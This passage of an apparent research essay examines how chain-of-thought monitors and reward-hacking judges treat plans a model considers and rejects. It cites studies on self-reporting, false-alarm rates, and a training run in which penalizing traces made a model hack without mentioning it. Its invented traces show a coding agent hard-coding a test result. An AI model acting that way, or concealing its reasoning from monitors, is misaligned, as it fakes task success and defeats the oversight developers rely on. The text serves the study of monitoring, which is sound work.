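Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Under the GRPO formula given earlier, a response gets an advantage of about 2.6 if it is the only one the judge accepts in a group of eight, and about 0.6 if it is one of six accepted.

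The same reasoning could apply to replies that abandon a right answer, which are probably far more common than a lone "{". If 4% of replies did this and the judge accepted 20% of them, their exposure would be about 2.0, slightly above 1.9, the lowest exposure at which Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation. That threshold may not carry over to other models or patterns. On easy problems, training would still discourage such replies, because the judge would accept them less often than the rest of the group. On problems where the judge accepts only one reply in six, a 20% acceptance rate is above average, and training could make such replies more common.

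## How do monitors treat a plan that the model considered and then rejected?

Some monitors flag a plan even if the model rejected it, because their instructions count misbehavior in the trace as well as in the result. Others flag only what the model did. Published error rates don't show how often rejected plans cause false alarms, because they don't separate these cases from other mistakes.

A grader can ignore an answer that the model abandoned, since it compares only the final answer with the reference. A monitor usually has no reference answer, so it has to judge whether anything in the trace or the actions amounts to misbehavior. A thought can be informative even if the model dropped it. For this reason, OpenAI studies what its alignment research blog calls "metagaming", which is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model was given. Metagaming does no harm in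 itself, but a model needs it to get around safeguards.

### Mentioning, weighing, adopting and acting

A model *mentions* an option when the option appears in its trace, and *weighs* it when the trace includes reasons for or against it. The model *adopts* the option when it commits to it in the trace, and *acts* on it by carrying it out, for example by editing a file. A monitor can use any of these four steps as its threshold for flagging.

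Suppose a coding agent has to fix a function that reads prices. A test expects 1299 for the input "1,299", but the function returns 1. The trace runs:

> The expected output is 1299. I could return 1299 whenever the input is "1,299", and the test would pass, but every other price with a comma would still come out wrong. The function stops reading at the comma, so I'll remove commas before converting.

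The agent then makes that change, and the test passes. It mentioned and considered hard-coding the result, but did not adopt the idea or act on it.

In the reverse order, the model abandons a good intention:

> The function stops reading at the comma, so I'll remove commas before converting. But some prices use a comma as the decimal point, and handling both would take a while. I'll return 1299 whenever the input is "1,299".

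This time the agent hard-codes the result. The table shows which runs a monitor would flag under each standard, with two more cases for comparison.

| What the model does | Mentioning | Weighing | Adopting | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that hard-coding isn't allowed, then fixes the code | Flag | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| Considers hard-coding, rejects it, fixes the code | Flag | Flag | No flag | No flag |
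| Decides to hard-code, changes its mind before editing | Flag | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| Plans a fix, then hard-codes the result | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |

All four standards flag the last run. A monitor could still miss it by giving too much weight to the opening plan or by reading only the start of a long trace. If the model had written only the first sentence of that trace and then hard-coded the result anyway, a monitor would have to check the code to notice the hard-coding.

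The best standard for flagging a plan depends on the monitor's purpose. A monitor that has to stop an action in time needs to flag a plan when the model adopts it. Someone studying whether a model is inclined to cheat may also want to know which plans it considered, but flagging all of those produces many false alarms. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, a model hard-codes a result 10 times and considers doing so but decides against it 100 times. A monitor that flags every run in which the model considers hard-coding would catch all 10 real cases but also flag 100 honest runs, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

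### How instructions define a case

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, use two standards. They tested whether four open-weight models would report their own misbehavior through a tool. Some tasks were math or science problems with a planted hint, and others were requests for advice that included personal details about the user that should not affect the answer. GPT-5 read each full session and decided whether there was anything to report. Many of the test cases and the basis for GPT-5's prompt came from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025).

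For the planted hints, the judge rates severity as none, low, medium or high. "Low" means that misbehavior appeared in the model's thoughts or actions but did not affect the output, and it still counts as a case the model should have reported. A model that decides to copy the hint and then solves the problem itself would probably get this rating. The rating is less clear if the model only considers the hint and rejects it, because the prompt also has the judge consider whether the model ignored the hint or used it only as a late check.

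For personal details, the standard is closer to whether the model acted on them. Under the judge's prompt, a "mere mention" of a detail doesn't count unless it shapes the recommendation.

Whether rejected plans count as cases to report affects the main result. When reporting was optional, models reported only about 16% of the cases that the judge thought they should have. This low rate is less worrying if many of the unreported cases were low-severity ones in which the model had dropped a bad idea.

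The models also rated severity far more leniently than the judge did. Of 478 reported cases that the judge rated medium or high, the models rated 474 as low. Golchin and Wetter's statement that models never self-report high-severity misbehavior seems to depend on the models' own labels, since the models reported some cases that the judge considered serious.

*FrogNano* (2026) describes a judge for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, such as by hard-coding a test result. Rules that take little compute first flag suspicious runs of a coding agent, and the judge then removes the false alarms. Its prompt includes the warning "Most candidates are false positives" and instructs the judge to say when the evidence doesn't clearly establish hacking.

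In the example of 1,000 runs, suppose such a judge keeps 9 of the 10 real cases and only 5 of the 100 rejected plans. The share of flags that are correct would rise from 9% to 64%. But the warning may also make the judge dismiss real cases, and the judge can't recover anything that the first stage missed.

### Flagging a hint the model resisted

*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest published examples of a monitor flagging a rejected idea. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the reasoning trace.) The researchers gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or a metadata field naming an option. A second model then looked for misbehavior.

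The monitor's prompt is modeled on an earlier one by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. It lists warning signs, including reliance on metadata hints, and tells the monitor to report no misbehavior if the evidence is insufficient. It has no rule for an idea that the model raises and then drops.

In one example, the metadata listed C as the answer. The model wrote that its own analysis pointed to B, considered whether the metadata might be wrong, and stayed with B. The monitor flagged this as reliance on the metadata. In another example, a model reconsidered a chemistry question step by step, and the monitor described this as circular thinking and treated it as a sign of misbehavior. These are selected examples, so they show that the mistake happens but not how often.

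Yang and colleagues do report overall rates. For Qwen3-14B, they give a false-alarm rate of 54.7% and a miss rate of 2.28%, both as shares of all responses. But they didn't get these rates by counting false alarms and misses. They multiplied averages:

$$\text{false alarms} = F \times K \qquad \text{misses} = (1-F) \times I$$

Here *F* is the share of all responses that the monitor flagged, *K* is the share in which the model kept its original answer despite the cue, and *I* is the share in which it switched to the answer the cue suggested. The products are correct only if the monitor flags resisted cues as often as followed ones, in which case it couldn't distinguish the two.

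A perfect monitor would therefore score poorly. If *K* is 62% and *I* is 19%, it would flag only the 19%, but the formulas would still give it a false-alarm rate of about 12% and a miss rate of about 15%.

Working backward from the published averages for Qwen3-14B gives roughly those values of *K* and *I*, with *F* at about 88%, but only roughly because the averages cover several datasets and kinds of cue. Still, if the monitor flagged 88% of responses and the model changed its answer in at most 38%, then at least 50% of all responses were flagged even though the answer hadn't changed. So the monitor seems to have been far too sensitive, even if the 54.7% isn't a real count.

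These false alarms also include responses in which the model never discussed the cue. Yang and colleagues had another judge mark whether a model acknowledged the cue, but told it to answer yes only if the model both mentioned the cue and relied on it for a significant part of its reasoning. A model that discussed the metadata cue and rejected it would get a no, so rejected cues are not a separate category in any of their results.

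The choice of monitor made a large difference. With the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini raised the most false alarms and missed little, while GPT-5-nano did the opposite. Yang and colleagues then introduced a stricter format that requires the monitor to quote its evidence, name the category and give a severity. A quotation makes a verdict easier for a person to check, but one taken from a rejected plan can look incriminating on its own, so the monitor would also need to quote the rejection.

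### Judges of reward hacking

Judges seem to do much better when the misbehavior is visible in the code. On unambiguous contest programming problems, *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that a GPT-5 judge had one false positive and no known misses. It also warns that larger programs are probably harder to judge, and that other researchers have had less success with such judges.

*BenchShield* (2026) shows that a judge can perform badly when it has no record of how the agent obtained its reward. The judge received only the task description, the record of the agent's run and the official result. It missed 65% of the runs with reward hacking and flagged 62.5% of the runs without it. Its accuracy was about 36%, worse than guessing. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 40 runs of each kind.

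A result below chance suggests that the judge looked for something other than what the labels measured. It may have flagged runs in which the agent discussed or tried a shortcut that never affected the reward, while missing exploits that the agent didn't describe. This is only a possible explanation, because the false positives aren't broken down that way. *BenchShield* separates the transcript, which shows what the agent attempted, from the outcome record, which shows whether the attempt affected the reward. An agent that tries to hard-code a result and fails has acted on the plan without benefiting from it, and evaluators have to decide whether that counts.

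Two model judges can agree with each other and still disagree with people. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Its two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of runs. People also labeled 25 deliberately difficult cases, and each judge matched them on only 19. The judges agreed on 23 of these cases, but people disagreed with them on 5 of those 23. This shows that a second model's agreement is a weak substitute for human labels, though the sample is too small and too unusual to estimate everyday accuracy.

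Agreement was lowest on tasks where the data contained nothing to learn, because the judges had different thresholds for what counted as noise. Two monitors could likewise read a trace carefully and still disagree about a rejected plan, if one flags a plan when the model considers it and the other only when the model adopts it.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) looks at why judges miss real cases of reward hacking. Some judges trusted a run because the user had agreed with what the model was doing. Others noticed that a solution did almost none of the required work but classed it as poor engineering. Judges were right more often when they compared what the model did with what an honest solution would have looked like.

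That comparison should help with both invented traces. An honest solution to the price problem removes the commas. The first agent removed them, whatever it had considered beforehand, and the second didn't, despite its opening plan. But none of these error rates is reported separately for rejected plans or late reversals, so there is no direct evidence that the comparison helps in such cases.

### A harmful draft and a safe reply

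Thinking is harder to distinguish from acting when the harm consists of text. Suppose a user asks for a phishing email. The model drafts one in its trace, decides it shouldn't help, and refuses. A monitor that reads the trace would find a complete phishing email, while one that reads only the reply would find nothing wrong.

If the trace stays hidden, the refusal prevented the harm, and the draft is mainly useful to the developer as evidence about the model. If the user can read the trace, as with many open-weight models, they have the email despite the refusal, so a monitor should flag the draft as an action. A safety test that scores only replies would record a successful refusal in both cases.

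The opposite case is a safe plan followed by a harmful reply. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explicitly leaves this case to separate evaluations. It measures whether a person could follow the reasoning in a trace, and a readable trace can still end in a plan that the model doesn't carry out.

Reading only the answer also misses a lot. In tests with misleading hints, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that when a model's trace acknowledged the hint's influence, the answer left this out 55.4% of the time. For two of the models, including gpt-oss-120b, the figure was above 90%. Acknowledgment in the answer but not the trace was very rare, at 0.5%. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither text acknowledged it, so access to the trace would not have been enough.

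The same work proposes flagging any difference in content between the trace and the answer as possibly omitted reasoning. This could help evaluators choose traces to inspect, but it would also flag most rejected plans. In the first price example, the agent has no particular reason to tell the user about the shortcut it didn't take. A narrower rule would flag a difference only if the omitted consideration had affected the result.

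### A penalty applied to the trace by accident

False alarms cause another problem if the monitor's verdict affects training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

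Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in the LessWrong thread *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes the run as small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often the model used words related to hacking. Over the same period, features of its solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The model therefore probably took more shortcuts even though it mentioned them less.

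In a comparable run without the penalty on the trace, talk of hacking stayed about constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though it comes from only one pair of small runs. The comparison matters because a model can hack without mentioning it for other reasons. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an open-source model that learned to hack while its trace described actually solving the problem. The researchers had only added a common training penalty that keeps a model close to its original version.

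The Google figures also allow a rough calculation. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 89 were mentioned in the trace and 11 were not. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, there would be 126 at the end, of which 80 were mentioned and 46 were not. Mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, much less than the 61% drop in the words.

The model may have used fewer such words each time it hacked. It may also have stopped discussing shortcuts it didn't take, including plans it rejected. Google's published percentages don't show which of these happened.

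### Why penalizing rejected thoughts could backfire

The rest of the argument is an inference, because no experiment described here penalizes only rejected plans. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses half a point if its trace discusses hard-coding:

| Trace | Code | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses hard-coding and rejects it | Fixed | 0.5 |
| Discusses hard-coding and adopts it | Hard-coded | 0.5 |
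| Doesn't mention hard-coding | Fixed | 1 |
| Doesn't mention hard-coding | Hard-coded | 1 |

The penalty depends only on the wording, so it doesn't favor the honest fix over the shortcut. Training with this penalty would make models less likely to write down their reasons for rejecting the shortcut, or their plan when they intend to take it.

If training penalizes a model for mentioning a shortcut, a monitor would learn less from a trace that doesn't mention one. Suppose the model hacks in 10 of 100 runs. Before the penalty, it discusses the shortcut in 9 of those 10 runs and in 20 honest runs where it rejects the idea. Of the 71 traces with no mention, 1 comes from a hack, or 1.4%. If the penalty reduces the mentions to 2 hacks and 2 honest runs, 8 of the 96 traces with no mention come from hacks, or 8.3%. The model hacks as often as before, but a trace with no mention is now about six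 times as likely to come from a hack.

Penalizing rejected plans might also make hacking more common. If writing down the objection to a shortcut helps the model avoid it, training the model not to write the objection would remove that help. As with cosmetic revisions, it's unclear whether such passages influence what the model does next, and the answer probably varies. A penalty could instead make the model think of shortcuts less often, which would be an improvement, but fewer mentions in the trace wouldn't show that this had happened.

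A safer design would penalize only the hard-coded result, so that a model could discuss the shortcut and reject it without being penalized. This still requires a reliable check of the code. The model may also still learn to obscure its reasoning, since Golchin and Wetter cite research in which training pressure on the output alone had that effect.
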